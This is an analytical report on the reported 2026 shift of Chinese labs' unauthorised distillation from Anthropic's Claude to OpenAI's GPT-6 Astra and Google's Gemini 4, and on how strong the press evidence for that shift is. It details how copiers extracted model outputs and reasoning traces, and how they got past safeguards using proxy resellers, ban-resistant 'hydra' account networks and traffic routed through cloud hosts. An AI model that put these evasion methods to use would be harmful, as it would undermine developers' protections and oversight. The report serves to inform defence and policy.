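# The reported shift of Chinese distillation from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026

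## Distillation, and how Chinese labs reach American models

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. American and Chinese companies began to dispute the practice once student and teacher belonged to different firms. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese labs of training on Claude's replies without permission. In late October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that two of the three, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December similar reports named Google's Gemini 4.

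Press coverage linked the reported shift from Claude to GPT-6 Astra to tighter safeguards at Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic must have made Claude harder to copy after February, and the copiers must have moved for that reason. Switching to another lab's model because of the first lab's defences is called displacement. A copier might also switch simply because a better model has come out.

### From prompts to a trained student

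Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. It first writes prompts, perhaps hundreds of thousands, that each set a programming task. It sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply. A request and its reply are called an exchange, the unit Anthropic uses to count copying, and collecting outputs in bulk as training data is called extraction. The developer then removes duplicates, refusals and code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text.

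Language models handle text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, fine-tuning adjusts the student so as to lower

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The loss falls as the student comes to treat the teacher's wording as likely. Nothing in the procedure requires the teacher's weights, the stored numbers that make up a model and that labs guard closely.

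A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or hidden states, as explained in the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. If the teacher assigns one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the student can learn both figures. An outsider sees only the word that the teacher produces, so its results depend partly on how many outputs it can get.

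The prompts look like ones any paying customer might send. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example that casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. Anthropic grew suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

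A teacher can also help without supplying any text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A short program can score arithmetic, but more complex work is hard to score without a capable model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of rewriting an entire codebase in another programming language with every interconnected feature intact. For such tasks, a copier can send the student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme and train on the scores it returns. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. A student trained like this may not pick up the teacher's phrasing, so a search for borrowed wording could miss the distillation entirely.

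The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the developer trains a third model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewards the student when the third model fails to do so.

Reinforcement learning also uses up problems, and good ones are slow to write by hand. CNAS judges that China's industry for contracted expert data and training environments is underdeveloped compared with America's, which would make a strong model that writes tasks especially useful there. Anthropic says some copiers want a model to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described the Chinese developer Zhipu using Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and implement the tests.

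### Why copiers want the reasoning

Current models write out their working at length before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace. If a competition problem has a three-digit answer, a student fine-tuned on the answer alone has about one token to imitate and nothing that shows how to reach it. The trace may run to thousands of tokens and include setting up an equation, a wrong turn, and the check that caught it. Each of those tokens adds a term to the loss above, so the student is trained on every step, including the recovery from mistakes.

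Most labs now hide the trace for this reason and show a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Claude's API (its interface for programmers) also returns a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full trace when the conversation continues, so the customer can carry on a long task without ever receiving the trace itself. Anthropic says that summarising makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, though only experiments can show how much less.

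Copiers still seek a model's reasoning when the trace is hidden. They try to make the model write its reasoning into the visible reply or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, submit their own chain of reasoning and ask for a critique. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may be good training text, but it is not guaranteed to match the steps the model originally took to reach the answer.

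### The price of a million exchanges

Take a million exchanges in which the teacher's reply runs to 2,000 tokens:

1,000,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000,000

That is two billion tokens of training text. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the same list price for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2: $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the replies cost $80,000, and prompts of 200 tokens each add $1,600. With the older GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million output tokens, the replies would cost $100,000, or $50,000 with the batch discount listed on OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*. These sums leave out any reasoning that the model generates but doesn't show the buyer.

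Two billion tokens is a useful amount. CNAS cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that DeepSeek's whole supervised fine-tuning set for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, was 6.4 billion tokens. At $40 per million, that much output would cost $256,000. CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure distillation's effect properly would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even at list price the text is a small part of the budget.

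Real exchanges seem to run much longer than 2,000 tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS also cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. The number of exchanges is therefore only a rough measure of how much training text a copier took, since one campaign may yield several times as much text as another with the same number of exchanges.

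Speed is not a major obstacle either. OpenAI's published limits for GPT-6 Astra let an account on the highest standard tier send 15,000 requests a minute, enough to send the million in a little over an hour. Yet Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic suspected DeepSeek of spreading its traffic partly for throughput and reliability, but the larger reasons for using many accounts are that a single account sending this much traffic would stand out and that the companies concerned have no right to an account.

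### Whose model, and on what terms

A lab can distil its own models without anyone's permission, and a developer can distil an open model if the licence allows it. OpenAI also sells tools that let business customers build custom models from the outputs of OpenAI's models. CNAS cites the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 as an example of distillation by open developers.

Adversarial distillation is distillation from another company's model without permission and against its terms of use. The training step can be the same as in permitted distillation. CNAS uses the term more narrowly, for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary of the United States, which would exclude one American lab copying another. Anthropic prefers the term "illicit distillation" and defines it as covert and industrial in scale. Breaking terms of use is primarily a contract matter, but CNAS argues that buying service with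 fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under American law.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two objections to Anthropic's complaint. Some critics called the complaint hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted material and presume that this is fair use. Others saw it as an attempt to protect a commercial lead by encouraging rules against Chinese rivals. Both objections concern whether distillation is wrong, and neither settles whether it happened.

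Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. CNAS points out that once one of these models has absorbed capabilities from Claude or GPT, other Chinese developers can distil from it freely. A model may then carry traces of an American model that its own developer never queried.

### Routes around the regional rules

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. OpenAI and Google do not officially offer ChatGPT or Gemini in mainland China either. Demand there is still large, mostly for help with code, translation and drafting rather than for training models.

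Proxy resellers, which Anthropic and CNAS also call "transfer stations", serve that demand by selling access to a model through accounts they control, often to buyers the lab does not serve. The customer's software sends its request to the reseller's server, which passes it on under one of the reseller's accounts and sends the answer back. The lab therefore sees the reseller's account and location instead of the customer's. CNAS found many of these servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also found storefronts on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the leading seller of Claude access had more than 50,000 transactions.

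Resellers have sold Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a study by the publication ChinaTalk. They pool free trial credits, split subscriptions among several users and exploit educational discounts, and some pay with stolen cards. At that price, the $80,000 purchase above would cost $8,000. ChinaTalk worked largely from interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the 10% figure is better read as the lowest price some buyers reported than as the typical price.

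Labs ban the accounts they catch, and resellers plan for these bans. CNAS found that CloseAI, a reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Anthropic uses "hydra cluster" to mean a network of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts use false identities, stolen payment cards and keys taken from legitimate companies.

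That mixture makes it hard to attribute traffic to a particular company and to justify the attribution. CNAS sorts the clues into the content of prompts, the identity behind the account, the network address and the pattern of behaviour over time. A reseller can disguise all of these except the prompts, which the model has to read to reply.

Cloud platforms further limit what each company can see. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock as outlets alongside OpenAI's own API, and Amazon and other cloud companies also sell Claude. A request made through Bedrock goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with model providers. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give programmers one connection to many companies' models, can also hide the end user and spread a campaign over several hosts, so that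 each company sees only part of it. A lab that sees extraction fall on its own API cannot tell from that alone whether the copier stopped, switched to a rival, or continued through a cloud platform.

A lab can also copy a model without querying the model itself. Resellers often save their customers' conversations, in many cases without telling them, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs buy these transcripts. Banning accounts does not recover transcripts that have already been sold.

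A lab that trains on resold outputs may not know which model it has copied, because resellers sometimes route requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found that a proxy's "Gemini-2.5" answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 84% through Google's own service.

### The models and the sequence of events

The campaigns described in Anthropic's September report mainly targeted its Opus models. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all on sale by the summer of 2026, and Opus 5 by the end of August. Anthropic's most capable generally available line is Fable. Fable 5 came out around July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 凤凰网's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), a user-uploaded post on a Chinese news portal. Fable 5.2 was on sale by 17 November.

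OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Axios published *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Selected organisations got access first, and other customers got it over the following days. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Google's Gemini 4 probably came out after GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's launch comparison used Gemini 3.8 Flash as Google's entry.

The October report concerned updates to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash 1017 on 17 October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the week before the report (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, 2026). DeepSeek had at most 44 days with Astra before its launch, which is enough time to fine-tune an existing model but hardly enough to build a new one from scratch. Labs can also quickly change which model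 they distill. Anthropic says that MiniMax, the third lab it accused in February, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's outputs.
- 1 September 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic publishes a 154-page threat report with new cases, a date given in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.
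- 30 September 2026: OpenAI accuses Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).
- 17 October 2026: DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash 1017; Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro follows within days.
- 28 October 2026: The Information reports that both companies relied on GPT-6 Astra, a date given by RYT9, a Thai news site, in its own story the next day.
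- Early December 2026: press reports name Gemini 4 as the next target.

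## What the press reported between October and December 2026

The story that Chinese distillation shifted from Claude to Astra and then to Gemini comes from three news reports, two by The Information and one by Reuters. All three rely on unnamed sources. The exact wording of each report matters because dozens of outlets can repeat such a story within a day, and some add explanations that the original sources may never have given.

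### 28 and 29 October: DeepSeek and Moonshot use Astra

The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies, published the first report on Wednesday 28 October. The article opens by calling Astra the most powerful model OpenAI has released and describing Chinese labs as "one growing customer base" for it. Reuters summarised the article the next day. According to the Reuters text that Deccan Chronicle carried, DeepSeek and Moonshot "relied heavily on outputs" from Astra to train their latest models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017 both benefited. Reuters attributed this to The Information, which had cited people with direct knowledge of the matter.

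"Relied heavily" could mean, for example, that Astra's replies made up most of the text used for fine-tuning, or that Astra wrote practice tasks or scored the student model's attempts. The phrase is too vague to establish which, and it comes with no count of exchanges, tokens or accounts.

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented when RYT9 published its version on 29 October. *DeepSeek ve Moonshot AI, GPT-6 Astra ile Kendi Modellerini Eğitti* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Donanım Günlüğü, also said that OpenAI had not commented, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised steps against distillation.

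Outlets in India, Thailand and Turkey repeated the claim within about a day. All of their versions trace back to the one article in The Information, so they don't independently confirm it.

The claim about Moonshot has some support from another source. Ruberry reported that OpenAI had publicly accused the company four weeks earlier. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had traced a significant part of a campaign that began in July to individuals linked to Moonshot. OpenAI can see its own traffic, so its accusation is a different kind of evidence from an unnamed source's claim, but it doesn't confirm that Astra's outputs went into Kimi K3.1 Pro. The claim about DeepSeek has no comparable support in this coverage.

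The July date also complicates the reported move from Claude to OpenAI in the autumn. If OpenAI is right, people linked to Moonshot were already extracting outputs from OpenAI's earlier models over the summer, before Astra came out in September.

### How Anthropic's safeguards entered the story

RYT9's article, which follows the Reuters story closely, ends with Anthropic's statement from earlier in October that new measures had cut the data taken in distillation campaigns by about 90% to 99%. The paragraph before it covers OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot. The article presents both as background and does not connect Anthropic's measures with the choice of Astra. Donanım Günlüğü treats the figure the same way, under a heading about warnings from American companies.

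IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) made the connection a day later. Its summary states that, according to reports, the two companies used Astra's outputs "after Anthropic tightened safeguards against model distillation campaigns". The word "after" gives only the order of events, though most readers will infer a cause. The subheading warns that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and American companies' statements, and that no public technical evidence verifies them.

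Neither RYT9 nor Donanım Günlüğü reports anyone saying that a lab tried to keep using Claude, could no longer get enough of it, and went to OpenAI for that reason. The causal reading would need a statement like that to support it. Neither reports that DeepSeek or Moonshot had given up on Claude, either. The opening of The Information's article suggests a simpler motive, which is that OpenAI had released a very strong model and many people wanted it.

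### What six weeks with Astra allow

Astra had been out for 44 days when DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash 1017, and for 50 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on Friday 23 October. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model in one day, which suggests that a company copying a new model can spend little of that time on preparation.

Whether 44 or 50 days is enough depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict general text, often more than ten trillion tokens of it, and the run usually takes months. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. A lab can repeat post-training on a finished model as often as it likes.

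Both October releases were post-training updates, or close to it. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi website calls K3.1 Pro "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which came out in July, so K3.1 Pro's basic knowledge predates Astra. K3.1 Pro followed K3 by 84 to 114 days, depending on the day in July that K3 was released. Astra was on sale for the last 50 of those days, so Moonshot could have used it for roughly half of that time.

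DeepSeek's release list (2026) has two similarly named entries, V4.1-Flash on 10 September and V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. The Information's claim concerns the second. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a page for people who run the model themselves, describes 1017 as a weight update and a "minor update" to the model launched in September.

Astra can hardly have contributed much to that September model, which appeared only a week after Astra did. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) advertised that the model's cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far, needs a quarter of the fast memory its predecessor's did. A saving that large usually comes from the model's design, which a developer settles well before launch. So even if DeepSeek relied heavily on Astra for the October update, most of what V4.1-Flash can do was in place before Astra could have contributed.

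A rough calculation shows how easily fine-tuning fits into the window. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Suppose Moonshot fine-tuned it on 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of the set DeepSeek used for R1:

6 × (3 × 10¹²) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.15 × 10²³ operations

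A thousand data-centre chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one pass over the text in about 288,000 seconds, or a little over three days. Three passes would take ten days. The actual time is probably shorter, because models of this size usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Collecting the text could also be quick under OpenAI's published rate limits, though a copier hiding its requests among many accounts would take longer.

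Reinforcement learning takes longer, because the student model has to generate its attempts, and a single attempt at a long programming task can take hours. Moonshot says it used substantially more computation for this stage of K3.1 Pro and trained across "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot would not have had to start from scratch in September, because a lab with such a run already under way could add tasks written by Astra or use Astra to score attempts.

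The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro also looks like the work of post-training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, collected scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding agents at a command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Software security | 58% | 95% |
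| AutomationBench-AA | Business software workflows | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions across many disciplines | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |

The model's large gains came on tasks where it takes many steps, checks the result and tries again. Its scores on the more academic tests barely changed. Either training on long records of Astra at work or the reinforcement learning that Moonshot credits could produce this pattern. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, so the 54-point jump on Terminal-Bench probably overstates how much the model improved at coding in general.

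K3.1 Pro also beats Astra, its alleged teacher, on some tests. Moonshot's comparison gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 58.2% for Astra. A model trained only to imitate Astra would not normally outperform it, although training only on Astra's successful attempts can lift a model somewhat above Astra's average. Something besides imitation probably contributed. Astra leads on a scientific version of the same benchmark, scoring 68.1 to K3.1 Pro's 38.1. Moonshot combined its own test results with outside results obtained under different conditions, so small gaps mean little.

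An earlier DeepSeek model shows why a sudden jump in performance is poor evidence of copying from Astra in particular. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a fine-tuned version of V4-Flash from the end of July solved 82.7% of the problems on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 61.8% for the preview version. DeepSeek made that gain about a month before Astra existed. It may have drawn on another American model, but the gain alone doesn't show whether it did.

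The calendar is therefore compatible with The Information's claim, provided that the claim is about improving models that DeepSeek and Moonshot already had.

### 26 November: Moonshot turns to Google and Meta

Reuters, citing its own sources, reported on Thursday 26 November that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

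This is much better evidence about motive than anything in the October coverage, because someone with knowledge of the company links its difficulties to the safeguards. But Reuters described a turn away from both OpenAI and Anthropic, towards Google and Meta, so the report does not show why Moonshot had used Astra in the first place.

The same person gave a second reason, that the latest releases from Google and Meta made them attractive substitutes. Other evidence makes this plausible. RYT9's headlines for 29 October include Google's launch of Gemini 4 Carbon, which had topped a ranking ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the Artificial Analysis results that Franzen reported, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1,857 on a test of professional work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866. A lab looking for the best available teacher might have tried both models even if nobody had tightened controls.

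The appeal of the new models alone does not easily explain why Moonshot's work slowed. If Moonshot had simply found better teacher models, it would have had no reason to blame safeguards for delays. Most likely, the safeguards slowed its work and the new models offered a partial way round them, though this interpretation depends on one person's account.

Reuters also reported that Z.ai, as Zhipu calls itself abroad, had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, according to two people. The company had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the two people partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap.

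A model can be late for many reasons, and an employee or partner of a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame an outside obstacle. The source called the safeguards only part of the reason, which makes the account somewhat more believable. New American rules on renting computing power abroad, in force from 19 November, could delay GLM-5.5 further, to early 2027 or later. The rules also make it difficult, from that date, to separate the effect of blocked distillation from that of scarcer chips. Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented computers overseas. Losing them altogether could delay its next major model, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027.

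### 3 December: a rush to Gemini 4

The third report, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, widens the claim from one company to many. It says Chinese developers are rushing to extract capabilities from the latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI "cracked down on similar attempts in recent months", and again cites people with direct knowledge. This time the headline and first sentence both mention the crackdown, so the link to safeguards is The Information's own reporting.

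*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the article, which it dates to Thursday 3 December. According to the summary, Chinese developers were querying two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, with query patterns that closely resembled distillation by Chinese companies. It was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The gains from distilling Gemini had so far been limited. Google had not commented publicly, and the companies doing the distilling were not named.

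The account bans are the most concrete detail in any of the three reports, since Google could confirm or deny them from its own records. The description of Google's internal findings must come, directly or indirectly, from somebody who has seen them, so Google's own staff or contractors are a likely source for part of the story. They could easily see a surge in traffic but would find it much harder to know why it began.

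Faisal writes that Google officially released Carbon and Neon on 2 December, one day before The Information's article, which leaves little time for a surge, an investigation and a round of bans. RYT9's October headline and Reuters' November mention of Google's latest releases both suggest earlier access, at least to Carbon. Google may have opened the models to some customers in October and to everyone in December, though neither outlet says so. If so, developers would have had about five weeks with Carbon, which could also explain why they had gained little from it.

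Some access may have come through another marketplace. Faisal reports that by 30 November, 18 Gemini models and eight OpenAI models had disappeared from the international version of Token Exchange, a marketplace owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Google and OpenAI indicated that the listings were unauthorised. The listings don't show that anyone bought access to train a rival model.

Faisal concludes that whenever one major lab locks down, extraction moves to the next leading model. The November and December reports fit that pattern. The October report fits it only if Anthropic's measures drove DeepSeek and Moonshot to Astra, which the wire coverage did not establish. Each new target had also just released a strong model, so the sequence would look much the same if copiers were simply following the newest and best models.

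Faisal cites Dataconomy, another news site, for the claim that Moonshot used Google and Meta models. Reuters had reported the same thing a week earlier. All three reports may rest on the word of one person, so counting them as three sources could overstate the evidence.

### What unnamed sources can and cannot establish

People inside or close to a lab can provide information that OpenAI's traffic records lack. OpenAI may see thousands of accounts asking Astra for worked programming solutions, but it cannot see the meeting at which engineers decide to stop using Claude, or the training run that uses Astra's replies. A source who was at that meeting can say why the lab switched from Claude to Astra, and a source who prepared the training data can say whether it included Astra's replies. A source with "direct knowledge" may have this kind of access, or may be an investor who heard about the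 decision from a founder.

The sources may also have had reasons to slant their accounts. Someone at a delayed Chinese lab has a reason to blame foreign safeguards, and someone at an American lab has a reason to present those safeguards as effective, or Chinese progress as copied. These motives don't make the accounts false. Reporters at The Information and Reuters presumably knew who their sources were, but readers don't, so they can't allow for these motives or tell whether some of the same people spoke to both outlets.

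The missing numbers are a bigger problem for the claim of a shift. Showing that a lab switched from Claude to Astra, rather than adding Astra, requires figures for both models before and after the change, and none of these accounts includes them. Suppose a lab took 10 million exchanges from Claude in August, then 10 million from each model in October. An insider could truthfully say in October that the lab relied heavily on Astra, even though its extraction from Claude had not fallen and its total extraction had doubled.

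The later coverage includes no denial from DeepSeek or Moonshot and no correction of the October report. Their silence is weak evidence of whether they trained on Astra. A lab that had done so would be admitting to a breach of OpenAI's terms if it confirmed it, and a lab that had not would have trouble proving it without showing outsiders its training data.

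## Anthropic's records of extraction from Claude, February to September 2026

Anthropic has published counts of exchanges, which the press reports lack, but only up to July. It gave them in a post on its website on 23 February, a letter to two American senators dated 10 June, and the last chapter of its September threat report.

### What Anthropic counted

In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of them, targeting Claude's skill at using software tools and at agentic programming, in which a model works through a long task in many steps. Moonshot made more than 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

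DeepSeek's count was much smaller, at a little over 150,000. Besides reasoning and scoring, the company asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

In its June letter, Anthropic told the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a fourth company. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). That is more than the three labs' February counts combined.

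By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and published counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period, with May to July taken as 92 days.

| Lab | Anthropic's figure from | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | – |
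| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1,640,000 |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
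| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 864,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods too different in length to rank the labs by their totals. At its July pace, DeepSeek would have passed Moonshot's three-month total in 27 days.

The September report has no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that it was meant to collect users' conversations. These transcripts come from ordinary customers' requests, so Anthropic's counts of extraction probably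 miss many of them.

### Two figures for Alibaba

The two Alibaba counts overlap between 1 May and 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are compatible, though. If the traffic in the June letter was spread evenly, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and early June. Subtracting those from the September total leaves

151 million − 23 million = 128 million

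for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.3 million a day. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. On the same assumption, Alibaba's total from 22 April to the end of July was roughly 157 million.

An average of 2.3 million exchanges a day is more than three times the rate in the June letter. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have found older traffic it had missed. Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts and says Alibaba moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. If Anthropic linked some of those accounts to Alibaba only after writing to the senators, the September count would include May exchanges missing from the June count.

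The account numbers are harder to match. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives nearly 5,000 for the first pool and no figure for the second. On the peak day, about 3,500 accounts sent an average of some 860 exchanges each. In February, the average had been under 700 per account over a whole campaign.

### Did extraction from Claude really grow?

Anthropic recorded far more extraction after February. Moonshot's count rose from 3.4 million to 23 million, and DeepSeek's from 150,000 to 12.1 million. If the two companies moved away from Claude because of Anthropic's defences, they did so late or only partly.

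Better detection would also raise the counts. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) earlier in 2026, and it now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Linking one large proxy network to a lab could add millions of exchanges to that lab's total at once.

The February counts have no dates, so the rates can be compared only roughly. If the counts covered about three months, Moonshot's measured rate rose about sevenfold and DeepSeek's about five-hundredfold. Better detection alone could explain Moonshot's increase if Anthropic had been catching one exchange in seven over the winter. For it to explain DeepSeek's, Anthropic would have had to miss more than 99% of DeepSeek's traffic in its first investigation. That could have happened if DeepSeek had a second supplier that Anthropic hadn't found, and the 14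 days in July may have been unusually busy. Still, DeepSeek's use of Claude probably did increase.

Exchanges are also a poor measure of training text. An agent's software usually sends a new request after every step and includes the conversation so far, so a 50-step task can produce 50 exchanges that mostly repeat one another. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert estimated for the February ones, they would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. The lower figure is more than 200 times the estimated size of the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1, and Alibaba is very unlikely to have needed that much distinct text for fine-tuning.

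Zhipu's figures have a similar problem, because a single reasoning trace could be counted at least twice. The company captured Claude's traces and sent them back to Claude for cleaning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning system in ten days in June, and says that most of the more than 3 million exchanges it attributed to Zhipu in those days served the same purpose. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and with its research on model design, and the published total does not separate that work from the collection of training text.

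DeepSeek was still making more than 800,000 exchanges a day with Claude in July, and Moonshot made at least 23 million between May and July. These figures are evidence against an early departure from Claude, even if DeepSeek had been taking just as much over the winter without Anthropic noticing. OpenAI says the campaign it linked to people at Moonshot began in July, so Moonshot was probably using both companies' models that month.

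Anthropic gave no total for any lab after July, so the counts end before Astra's release. Extraction from Claude could have fallen sharply in the autumn, and these figures would not show it.

### Customers' conversations sent to Claude

In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers, which it had not alleged in February. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some customers' Kimi requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts and returned Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models.

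Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 30,000 a day, while Moonshot averaged 250,000 exchanges a day from May to July. If those ten days were typical, forwarded requests made up roughly an eighth of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude.

DeepSeek's servers checked incoming requests for text that identified certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and tagged the customers using them. DeepSeek then relayed requests from some of the tagged customers to Claude Opus.

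Xiaomi, by contrast, gave its customers answers from its own MiMo models and later replayed their conversations and coding sessions to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Anthropic's evidence is mainly the timing, since most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending.

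Real customers' work is valuable for training because it contains messy, many-step problems that take a long time to invent. It also helps hide the extraction, because a filter that looks for thousands of variations on one prompt will find little in requests that thousands of unrelated people wrote. Forwarding could also mislead people comparing models, since a developer who tested DeepSeek through one of the tagged tools may have been testing Claude.

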